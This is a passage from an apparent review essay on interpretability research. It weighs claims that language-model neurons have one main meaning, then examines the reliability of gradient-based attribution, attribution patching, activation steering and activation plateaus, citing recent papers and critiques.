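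The figures for Qwen3-32B, a larger model released by Alibaba, are for neuron poles instead of neurons. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A neuron can have a different job at each pole, so these percentages do not directly give the share of neurons with one meaning.

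Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says that the numbers depend on what counts as "one thing" and on the cutoff for weak activations. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. It appears to have a single meaning only if those weak responses are left out; including them gives it several related meanings.

In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable. This figure is not directly comparable with the 90 per cent figure, because the two come from different models and are based on different criteria. The blogger thezvi also points this out in *I Can See Everything*. In the OpenAI project, one language model wrote a description of each neuron, another used it to predict the neuron's activations, and the neuron counted as interpretable only if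 the predictions scored well enough. A neuron can have one main function and still fail this test because the description is poor or the activations are hard to predict.

### Objections to the essay

IBTimes UK reported that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of the examples still look polysemantic.

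The looseness matters because a chain of related things can connect almost anything. If every concept has 20 close relatives, we could reach as many as 8,000 concepts at the third step from one relative to the next. If a neuron counts as having one meaning whenever each of its responses is related to another, very few combinations of responses would be evidence against a single meaning. "Iy" and "do it yourself" are obviously linked once we know about "diy", but a rater who is free to look for such links will often find them.

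Nanda's other objections would apply even if every neuron had one main meaning. Hindustan Times reports his concern that understanding part of what a neuron does may not give a complete picture. A neuron that responds to pointed objects could also contribute to a harmful plan when it is active together with another representation. According to Head Topics, he also argues that a full understanding has to explain how neurons connect into circuits. The same meaning can contribute to different behaviours depending on what else is active.

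*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, mentions two other sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. That estimate can be consistent with Cammarata's percentages, because labelling a neuron requires much less understanding than explaining what the network does with it.

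Older evidence also suggests that neurons can be the wrong units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons with principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, in the image classifier AlexNet. The most important principal components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and participants in a user study found them easier to interpret. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet, like the original InceptionV1, predates the architectural improvements that he thinks made neurons readable. Repeating the comparison on his retrained network would show whether AlexNet's older architecture explains the result.

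### The technical paper and its replies

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published the promised companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studied a different Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture-of-experts model: it contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. The paper listed three results that would have counted against neurons as units. Neurons might have no identifiable roles, respond to a range of inputs that no short description covers, or be impossible to describe precisely enough to predict their activity.

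They report that most neurons have either one role or one that matters far more than the rest. To identify roles, they traced which earlier components drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, so two kinds of text can belong to one role if the network processes them in the same way. Their automated research agents then wrote descriptions and tested them in three ways:

- A language model used the description to judge whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random text.
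- A simulation of the neuron's strong activations, based on the description, recovered 73 per cent of the restorable damage from removing the neuron.
- The agents wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

A vague description could fail these tests, so passing them is much better evidence than a count of neurons that seem to make sense. But a description that is 95 per cent accurate against random text can still be wrong about most of the passages it flags. Suppose a neuron is active in 1 passage in 1,000, and the description is right about 95 per cent of active passages and 95 per cent of inactive ones. Among 100,000 passages, it would correctly identify 95 active ones and wrongly flag 4,995 inactive ones. Inactive passages that closely resemble active ones would be a harder test than random text.

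Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons truly have more than one meaning. They find that descriptions of neurons work best for strong activations, which have most of the effect on the model's predictions. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert neurons' activations to zero on each token raised the model's average prediction error by only 2.9 per cent.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researchers inneratom-ai (2026), tested this last claim on 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The researchers measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to limit the increase in error to 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, as one would expect on Cammarata's view. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose steeply.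 The same happened, to different degrees, in all four families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token.

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

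Goodfire's figure of 7.8 per cent also leaves out one expert that is always on, which the researchers did not prune. With that expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that the same rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12 per cent are enough. Even with a perfect label for every neuron, a full account of one token in the largest Gemma model would have to include 286,000 neurons, though none of this shows that the neurons have several meanings.

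*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, looks at what neurons contribute to a model's output instead of what activates them. It describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 that promotes the word "John" for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix software with religion, but its output is the same in both cases. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

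That figure covers only concepts that a neuron contributes at the same moment. A neuron could still do unrelated things at different times, for example when its activation changes sign. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. A model can therefore spread its knowledge of a fact across many neurons even when each neuron can be interpreted on its own.

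### What would refute "one main meaning"?

Researchers can test the claim that most neurons have one main meaning only if they first decide how weak an activation they will include, what makes two responses related, and how much of a neuron's activity or effect the main meaning must cover. For example, they could test whether, for at least 80 per cent of neurons, a single description of up to ten words accounts for at least 90 per cent of the neuron's effect on the output.

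The description must then predict the neuron's activity on unseen inputs. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports such a test on a network that allows only a few neurons to be active at once. A language model described each of 100 random neurons from the examples that activated it most strongly, then used the description to sort 20 new examples into active and inactive. It was right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is a 43 per cent improvement on an ordinary network with the same prediction error, which implies that the ordinary network scored about 61 per cent. Tigges and colleagues got far better results from an ordinary large model, but they used more elaborate descriptions and a different test, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the neurons.

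The choice of text can also affect the result. A description that holds on ordinary web pages could miss a second meaning that appears only in, say, computer code or an unusual language. Shone and Dunlap mention a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises the issue in reply to both Goodfire publications, pointing out that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

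People other than the authors should do the scoring, without knowing what result to expect. Their agreement would need to be corrected for chance, for example with Cohen's kappa, because two raters who each call 90 per cent of neurons single-meaning at random will agree on 82 per cent of them. The inneratom-ai researchers plan a labelling study of Cammarata's 90 per cent claim.

Raters also need some neurons with known answers. We could make fake polysemantic neurons by mixing the strongest examples from two unrelated real ones, and hide them among the rest. Let f be the share of fakes that raters wrongly say have one meaning. If they always recognise real single-meaning neurons, and the other real neurons are as easy to misjudge as the fakes, the share they report is

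p + (1 − p)f,

where p is the true share. A reported 90 per cent means a true share of about 83 per cent if f is 40 per cent, but only 50 per cent if f is 80 per cent.

Researchers could test whether training produced the meanings by applying the same labelling rules to an untrained copy of Qwen3-32B with random weights. The random-direction baselines that Tigges and colleagues use cannot test this, because they compare neurons with other directions in a trained model.

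A further test could distinguish superposition from recursive generalization. If a network packs unrelated concepts together arbitrarily, retraining it from a new starting point should produce different combinations. With 1,000 concepts stored in random pairs, the chance that a given concept gets the same partner again is 1 in 999. If cats and the fronts of cars shared a neuron in run after run, the pairing would not be arbitrary. If researchers labelled the groups before comparing the runs, knowing which groups had recurred could not influence the themes they found.

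## Do outputs change smoothly with inputs?

Many explanation methods score each part of the input by how much it affects the output. For an image, each pixel gets a score, and researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map. Most of these methods rely on the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each input number. Their scores therefore hold for larger changes to the input only if the slopes stay fairly steady.

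### Turning slopes into scores

The simplest method, the raw gradient, uses the slope for each input as its score. For a linear function such as 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, the slopes are 2 and −3 everywhere, so the scores correctly predict the effect of a change of any size.

The raw gradient can miss an important input if the output has levelled off. Suppose the output equals x until x reaches 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although reducing x to 0 would reduce the output to 0 as well. Integrated gradients, a method that addresses this problem, averages the slopes along a straight path from a baseline b, often a black image, to the input x:

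score of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average slope with respect to xᵢ along the path.

With a baseline of 0, the slope in this example is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half. The score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to an image, calculates the gradient, repeats this about 50 times and averages the gradients. LIME, another common method, needs no gradients. It runs the model on many altered copies of an input and fits a linear formula to the outputs.

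### How far a slope can be trusted

If the curvature is at most β, a straight-line prediction is off by at most βd²/2 at a distance d. If the slope is 2 and we move the input by 0.5, the predicted change is 1. When β is 1, the true change is between 0.875 and 1.125. When β is 100, the prediction may be off by 12.5, so the output could fall by 11.5 or rise by 13.5. With a slope of 2, we can be sure of the direction of the change only for distances below 4/β, which is 4 when β is 1 and 0.04 when β is 100. Attribution patching makes the same kind of straight-line estimate for internal activations.

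Distances between images are also larger than they look. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If we change each by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, few people will notice, but the image moves a distance of √150,528 × 0.01, or about 3.9. Even if β is 1, the straight-line prediction could be off by 7.5.

Image networks often have creases, where the slope jumps, so no finite β holds across them. Smilkov and colleagues see no reason to expect the usual ways of training to produce smoothly varying slopes. They gradually changed one image into a noisy copy that looked identical to people, and plotted the slopes for a single pixel along the way. The slopes fluctuated strongly, although the network classified every image on the path correctly. A slope may therefore fail to describe even changes too small to see, though one pixel in one image is too little evidence to tell how common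 this is.

### Does a slope rule anything out?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what an explanation tells someone who does not already know the function. Their definition works as follows:

1. Before the explanation, the recipient knows the function's output at one input, and knows that the function belongs to some class, such as all linear functions.
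2. The explanation rules out every function in the class that would have received a different explanation at that input.
3. The explanation is informative if the remaining functions have a lower Rademacher complexity than the functions that were possible before.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. To calculate it, we pick n inputs at random and toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1. We then find the function f in the class that makes

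(σ₁f(x₁) + σ₂f(x₂) + … + σₙf(xₙ)) / n

as large as possible, where each σ is a label, and average this maximum over many repetitions. A class with only one function scores 0, because a fixed function has no way of adapting to the coin tosses. A class that can fit any labels gets a high score.

For example, let the input be a number between −1 and 1, and let n be 1. We know that the output at 0 is 0, and the explanation adds that the slope there is also 0. If the function is a straight line with a slope of at most 1, the best match to a label at x is |x|, which averages 0.5. After the explanation, only the flat line remains, and the complexity is 0. The same calculation for other classes of differentiable functions (those with a slope at every point) gives these values:

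| What we know about the function in advance | Complexity before learning the slope | Complexity after learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, slope at most 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slope at most 1, curvature at most 1 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| Slope at most 1, curvature at most 100 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| Slope at most 1, any curvature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Outputs between −1 and 1, any slope and curvature | 1 | 1 |

Günther and colleagues prove that the pattern in the last row holds for any number of inputs and any n. Given a function that fits the random labels as well as possible, we can bend it within a tiny region around the explained input to give it the required slope there, without changing its output at any labelled point. Learning the slope therefore does not reduce the class's ability to fit labels. The same proof works for functions that stay close to a straight line but may have small, steep wiggles,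 so a function can be simple overall and still have uninformative slopes.

Limiting a function's slope doesn't guarantee that its gradient is informative, because the function can still bend abruptly. Limiting the curvature as well does guarantee this, but the gradient may be only barely informative. With a curvature limit of 100, for example, the complexity falls by 1 per cent. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't measure how informative an explanation is, and that nobody knows which values of β allow useful explanations in practice.

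A method that uses more of the input space can have the same problem. SHAP fixes some inputs at their actual values and averages the output over possible values of the rest. An input's score is how much this average changes when that input is also fixed, averaged over different choices of the other fixed inputs. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth, given enough labelled points, but not for trees of unlimited depth.

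These theorems apply when someone knows only which class a function belongs to. A researcher who has the network can run a perturbation sweep instead. The definition also depends only on which functions are possible, not on how probable they are. If training strongly favours functions made of low frequencies, a slope might usually be a good guide even though it would be misleading for some functions in the class. The theorems neither support nor refute that claim, and testing it requires measurements on trained networks.

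### Guarantees for a whole neighbourhood

Günther and colleagues also show how to make a gradient informative without assuming that the function has limited curvature everywhere. The provider of the explanation limits the curvature only near the original input, by reporting a radius r and a number δ with the gradient. The provider guarantees that the gradients at any two inputs within r of the original differ by at most δ times the distance between those inputs. In the earlier example, with a slope of 2, a radius of 0.5 and δ equal to 1, the recipient knows that the prediction for a step of 0.5 is off by at most 0.125. Such an explanation is informative for all differentiable functions with limited slope. Without such a guarantee or evidence that the function is simple, Günther and colleagues doubt that local explanations can satisfy the European Union's AI Act, which gives some people affected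 by automated decisions a right to an explanation.

The guarantee also makes the smoothness assumption testable, because two inputs in the neighbourhood whose gradients differ by too much would refute it. Confirming it is much harder, since random checks can miss a small region where it fails. If that region is one millionth of the neighbourhood, an auditor needs about 3 million random inputs for a 95 per cent chance of hitting it.

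Outsiders may not even have access to the model. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied auditors who can only collect decisions with their explanations and check them for consistency. They proved upper and lower bounds on the number of queries such auditors need.

### Scores that add up

Many people like integrated gradients because it is complete, which means its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference value, such as the output at the baseline. It is also linear, so the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. SHAP has both properties too. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, proves that for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, methods with both properties can do no better than random guessing at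 inferring a model's behaviour.

For example, suppose a function has one input, x, and its output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline, x = 0, to 1 at the actual input, x = 1. Integrated gradients gives the input a score of 1. If the output instead rises to 1.5 at x = 0.75 and then falls back to 1 at x = 1, the score is still 1, because completeness requires the score to equal the total change in output. But a slight increase in x from 1 raises the output of the first function and may well lower the output of the second, so we can't tell from the score which to expect.

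The raw gradient gives the right direction in both cases if the change is small enough, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Averaging along a path therefore handles outputs that level off, but can discard the local information that the raw gradient provides. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on tabular data, raw gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could outperform SHAP and integrated gradients. On images, all the methods performed close to random guessing.

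*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) separately proves that scores for individual inputs can fail even on very simple functions if the inputs form a correlated group. A related problem occurs when the output is 1 only if two inputs are both 1. When both are 1, setting either or both to 0 lowers the output by 1. If each input gets a score of 1 for its own effect, the scores wrongly imply that changing both would lower the output by 2. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes scoring groups of inputs instead.

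### Explanations that change while predictions stay the same

An early study by Ghorbani and colleagues found that changes to an image too small for people to see can drastically alter the gradient explanation of a network's prediction without changing the prediction. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) attributes this instability to the irregular slopes of ordinary networks. According to *On the robustness of removal-based feature attributions*, theoretical work also links it to a lack of smoothness, and researchers have made explanations more stable by using smoother activation functions, penalising large weights or reducing curvature.

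A dishonest provider can also manipulate explanations, according to studies by Slack and colleagues and by Anders, Pasliev, Dombrowski and colleagues that Günther and colleagues cite. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value in real data. A model that computes x₁ + x₂ has slopes of 1 and 1. A provider who wants to hide the use of x₁ can replace it with a model that computes 2x₂. The predictions on real data stay the same, but the slopes are now 0 and 2. Both functions are linear, so no test of curvature would reveal the switch. Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for SHAP, whose scores also depend on combinations of inputs that never occur in the data.

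Myana and colleagues propose a more stable version of integrated gradients. At each step along the path from the baseline, their method divides the change in the output among the pixels, weighting each pixel in proportion to exp(g²/τ), where g is its slope and τ is a number the user sets. If two pixels have slopes of 1 and 2, the second gets 95 per cent of the change when τ is 1, 73 per cent when τ is 3 and 51 per cent when τ is 100. They report that across tests on 11 networks, their method's explanations were on average about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method, and did about equally well on tests of which pixels matter most.

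A high stability score alone is weak evidence of a good explanation, though. As τ grows, every pixel's share approaches the same value, so the map becomes very stable but shows almost nothing about which pixels matter. Myana and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the scores can change, but it depends on the network's largest slope and curvature, which generally can't be calculated for deep networks, so they choose τ by experiment.

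### Smoothing the network or smoothing the explanation

SmoothGrad produces cleaner maps, but they describe a different function. The average of the slopes of f at many noisy inputs is the slope of the averaged function

g(x) = average of f(x + noise),

so, with enough samples, SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of g rather than f. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) likewise describes it as an average over the neighbourhood of the input.

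The averaged function can be more useful than the original. Let f(x) = 2x + 0.01 sin(1000x), which is almost a straight line but has tiny, steep wiggles. At x = 0, its slope is 12. With noise that has a standard deviation of 0.01, the wiggles average out and SmoothGrad gives a slope of 2. For a step of 0.1, the raw gradient predicts a change of 1.2 and SmoothGrad predicts 0.2, while the true change is about 0.195. For a step of 0.0001, the raw gradient correctly predicts a change of about 0.0012, while SmoothGrad predicts only 0.0002. Which slope is better therefore depends on the size of the input change whose effect we want to predict.

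Averaging can also make a network look sensitive to small input changes that don't affect its output. Suppose the output is 0 until x is almost exactly 0.05, then jumps to 1. At x = 0, the true slope is zero. With noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1, SmoothGrad gives a slope of about 3.5, which implies that a step of 0.01 would raise the output by 0.035, when in fact the output would stay at 0. A reader would learn that the output changes somewhere nearby, but would expect it to rise gradually instead of suddenly.

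Some of the noisy copies are not valid images either. If a pixel's value is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 16 per cent of its noisy values are above 1. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats such samples as a source of noise and reports that this noise makes up as much as 12.6 per cent of SmoothGrad's maps.

Smilkov and colleagues could not tell whether the specks in raw gradient maps were a true record of how the network classifies images. They judged maps by eye, since they had no correct answer to compare them with. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, give evidence that at least some of the speckle comes from the network. They trained otherwise identical networks with smoothed versions of ReLU, the activation function max(0, z). The smoothed function is

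(1/k) ln(1 + e^(kz)),

whose curvature is never more than k/4 and which approaches ReLU as k grows. On three image datasets, one of them at two image sizes, networks with smoother activation functions had less grainy raw gradients.

To measure graininess, they break each map into waves and calculate the average frequency, weighting each wave by its strength. These are the values for small networks trained on Imagenette, a collection of photographs in ten classes, multiplied by 10,000:

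| Explanation method | ReLU network | Smoothed network (k = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0.202 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.196 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.205 |

Smoothing the activation function reduced the graininess of the raw gradient by 48 per cent. SmoothGrad reduced it by 27 per cent on the ReLU network, but by only 3 per cent on the network that was already smooth. SmoothGrad's map of the ReLU network is clean partly because of the method, whereas the smoothed network's map is clean because of the network itself. However, retraining does not help explain an existing ReLU network, because the smoothed network computes a different function.

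Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as the total squared difference between the gradients of the original function and those of the function that a method explains. The raw gradient has a gap of zero by definition. For other methods, the second function is usually not available, so they use the change in average frequency instead. This measure misses some large errors. If we moved a whole heat map 50 pixels to the left, wrapping it round at the edge, its frequencies would stay the same, so the estimated gap would be zero even though the map would highlight the wrong part of the picture.

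Other tests check whether the pixels with the highest scores matter to the network's answer. Myana and colleagues revealed an image's pixels in order of their scores and recorded how quickly the network's confidence in its answer rose. They also added pixels to a blurred image and recorded the network's accuracy. SmoothGrad came last on both measures for all six networks they tested, behind integrated gradients and several variants. Myana and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and networks may respond differently to partly revealed images than to ordinary ones. Still, the results are a reason not to choose SmoothGrad just because its maps look cleaner.

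### Text has no small changes

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, and no token lies halfway between "good" and "bad". The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and we can calculate the slope of the output with respect to those numbers, but a tiny change to them usually gives a list that corresponds to no token. If the nearest other token is a distance of 1 away and β is 100, the straight-line prediction for that swap could be off by 50, and we cannot reduce the error by choosing a smaller swap. We could measure the output at points between the two tokens, but the model never receives such inputs in normal use.

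Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, look for a smooth relationship between the weights a language model gives to a list of factors and the probability it reports for its answer. They ask the model to classify a text, such as a film review, and to report the probability, the factors and their numerical weights. They then change the weights slightly at random, send them back with the same text and factors, and ask for a new probability. After many repetitions, they fit a linear formula that predicts the reported probability from the weights.

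To decide how far the weights may move, they estimate the curvature and calculate the radius

(9mσ² / (nH²))^(1/(4 + m)),

where m is the number of factors, σ² is the variance of the random noise in the answers, n is the number of repetitions and H is the overall size of the curvature. They discard any larger changes. More curvature gives a smaller radius, as it should, but more noise gives a larger one. With five factors, doubling the standard deviation of the noise increases the radius by about 17 per cent. The radius therefore strikes a balance between errors from curvature and errors from noise, and doesn't guarantee that the relationship is nearly straight inside it.

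Chen, Ko and colleagues report that their linear formulas explain about as much of the variation in the probabilities as LIME's do. They conclude that language models' decisions have a locally linear structure, but do not claim to have found the mechanism behind them. Their experiment varies the weights in the prompt and leaves the text unchanged, so it does not show that the output changes smoothly with the text.

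The model might also produce a linear pattern by adding up the weights it receives. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same factors and weights without the review. If the reported probabilities followed a linear formula just as closely, the fit would not be evidence of how the model reads reviews.

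## Do effects inside the network change smoothly?

Researchers can change a language model's activations by any amount, even though they can't make very small changes to a text. Many methods assume that the effect of a change in activations is nearly proportional to its size. A separate assumption is that the activations for related inputs, such as the twelve months, lie on a smooth shape, so that the points between them also represent something in the network.

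### Estimating a patch from a slope

Activation patching needs a new run of the network for every component that researchers want to test. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B computes about 2.7 billion neuron activations, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching avoids all these runs. It estimates the effect of every patch from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which is the calculation that gives the slopes. The estimate is

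estimated effect = (a′ − a) · g,

where a is the activation in the original run, a′ is its value from the other input, and g is the slope of the output with respect to the activation, measured at a. The result is exact if the output follows a straight line between the two values.

The estimate can be badly wrong where a function has levelled off. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is close to 1 for large positive z and close to 0 for large negative z. Suppose a patch moves z from 6 to −6. The slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the estimated change is −12 × 0.0025, or about −0.03. The true change is about −0.995, so someone who trusted the estimate would wrongly conclude that the component hardly matters.

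Kramár and colleagues found that this happens in attention heads. When a token's score changes, the head's attention to that token follows the same S-shaped curve. Their improved version of the method recalculates the attention exactly and uses slopes only for the rest of the network.

They also found that the estimate can fail even when there is very little curvature. Suppose a patch raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through its effect on later layers, for a total of 0.1. If the estimate of the indirect part is −0.99, which is only 10 per cent too large, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. The improved version reduces this problem by repeating the calculation, each time setting the slopes through one layer to zero, so that the two parts don't always cancel.

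### How close the estimates come

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to shortlist components, then run real patches on those. A false positive adds only one run, but they may never find an important component that the estimates wrongly rank near the bottom. They therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components, which gives a statistical upper limit on the effect of any they missed. They compared how many runs each method needed to find the most important components in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching needed fewer runs than all the other quick methods, and the improved version needed fewer still.

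Other researchers have compared the estimates directly with real patches. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, did this for eight models on the task of choosing between two names. These are the correlations for four of the models, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 |
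| GPT-2 Large | 0.740 | 0.461 | 0.006 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.391 | 0.942 | 0.910 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 |

The residual stream is the running total that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Patching it changes more at once than patching one layer's attention output, so we might expect a straight-line estimate to be less accurate, and it was in seven of the eight models.

A correlation can make the estimates look better or worse than they are. If every estimate were half the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. One very inaccurate estimate can greatly lower the correlation, even if the rest are about right. In GPT-2 Large, the estimates are unreliable in some places, including the first MLP block.

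Rezaei Jafari and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which replaces the slopes with coefficients designed to be less noisy. It raised the lowest figure in the table from 0.006 to 0.956, but scored only 0.55 to 0.62 on Qwen2 7B.

The results vary just as widely outside language models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that control robots by turning images and written instructions into movements. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5. The accuracy of attribution patching therefore depends on the model and the kind of component, and anyone who relies on the method can test it by running real patches on a sample.

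### Correcting for curvature

Since the estimate fails when the output curves, we can improve it by measuring the curvature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the term

½ δᵀHδ,

where δ is the change in the activation and H is the table of curvatures at the starting point. For a single number, this is half the curvature times the square of the change. In the sigmoid example it adds about −0.18, so the estimate becomes −0.21, which is better than −0.03 but still far from −0.995. They also propose dividing the patch into several steps and measuring the slope and curvature again at the start of each. Five steps give −0.991 in the sigmoid example.

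A high ratio of the correction to the original estimate can be a sign that the estimate is far off. In the example, the ratio is about 6. On Pythia 410M, Zhang and Wang flagged every estimate with a ratio above 0.3. This caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

They tested attribution patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For each, they took the five components with the largest real effects and calculated the average error as a share of the range of real effects. This error ranged from 7 to 69 per cent. On the task of choosing between two names in GPT-2, a single correction reduced the error from 18 to 12 per cent, and five steps reduced it to 3 per cent. On the same task in Pythia 410M, the single correction overshot and raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent, while five steps reduced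 it to 18 per cent.

The corrections hardly helped with factual recall. In Pythia 410M, using five steps reduced the error only from 69 to 64 per cent. Averaging the slope at ten points along the path, as integrated gradients does, also gave 64 per cent. With enough steps, both methods should give the true effect unless the output jumps, so either the output changes very abruptly somewhere along the path or something in the comparison is wrong. Recording the output at, say, 100 points between the two activations would show which.

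Zhang and Wang also found that the curvature comes mainly from the rest of the network rather than from the patched component. For a neuron, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the neuron's own curve produced errors of more than 750 per cent. Researchers therefore can't tell from the patched component alone whether an effect will be linear.

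### Turning up the strength

Steering means changing a model's activations to alter its behaviour. If effects were linear, doubling the change would double the effect. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a blog post about some 20 hours of exploratory work on Gemma 2 2B, reports steering experiments at different strengths. The method takes the difference between the neurons' activations on two prompts, such as one that leads to "Austin" and one that leads to "Sacramento", and adds a multiple of this difference for selected neurons. The effect grew smoothly until the neurons received the full difference, and then levelled off.

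Predictions from slopes were about right for small groups of neurons and too high for large ones. Either curvature in each neuron's effect or interactions between neurons could cause this. A group of 100 neurons contains 4,950 pairs, and testing one neuron at a time doesn't measure interactions within those pairs.

One neuron's effect changed direction, so no single slope can describe it. Raising its activation by 0.25 to 2 made "Austin" slightly more likely relative to "the", but removing the neuron or pushing it far in either direction made "Austin" relatively less likely. This evidence comes from one small model and a few prompts, but the experiment is easy to repeat. Anyone who steers a model could publish the whole curve instead of the result at one strength.

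### Plateaus and sudden changes

An effect that levels off at high strength departs mildly from a straight line. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found a more serious departure at low strength: changes to an activation had almost no effect until they reached a certain size.

The researchers ran GPT-2 Small on ten-token passages. Early in the network, they rotated the last token's residual stream activations in random directions, keeping their overall length the same, and measured how far the model's predictions moved. The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moved the activations by 68 per cent of their length. When the researchers started from random activations instead of real ones, there was no such plateau.

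Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because of a theory that features in superposition slightly disturb one another, so the network needs some way to suppress small disturbances. The plateaus fit this theory but don't establish it. A commenter on their post pointed out that a model without superposition should have plateaus too, if it behaves correctly on ordinary text and the correct behaviour doesn't depend on tiny differences. Heimersheim and Mendel also acknowledge that GPT-2 may just behave oddly when its activations are unlike anything it normally produces.

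They also reported that moving towards another real activation changed the predictions sooner than moving in a random direction. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result because Lee and Heimersheim developed better comparison directions in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, and these may explain much of the difference.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied what happens on the way from one real activation to another:

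1. They chose two prompts, A and B, and recorded the residual stream at the last token after the first layer.
2. They calculated 50 evenly spaced points on the straight line from A's activations to B's.
3. They patched each point into the run on A.
4. They recorded how far the last layer's activations moved from their original values.

In a small Qwen2 model, how evenly the output changed between two prompts depended on how similar the prompts were. When the prompts were "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of" followed by "mist" or "dust", moving from one to the other changed the output at a nearly constant rate. When they were "The house at the end of the street was" followed by "very" or "in", moving from the first to the second had little effect at first, then a large effect over a short distance, then little effect again.

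The researchers repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on OLMo and Qwen2 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. In models with random weights, which serve as null networks here, the curves were close to straight lines, so the architecture alone does not produce the plateaus. The assumption of linear effects therefore fits the untrained models better than the trained ones.

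A line between dissimilar prompts usually crossed only one such boundary, though hundreds or thousands of internal gates changed sign along the way. These sign changes are much like the creases in a network built from max(0, z), and most of them evidently have little effect on the output. Counting creases would therefore poorly predict how abruptly a network's output changes.

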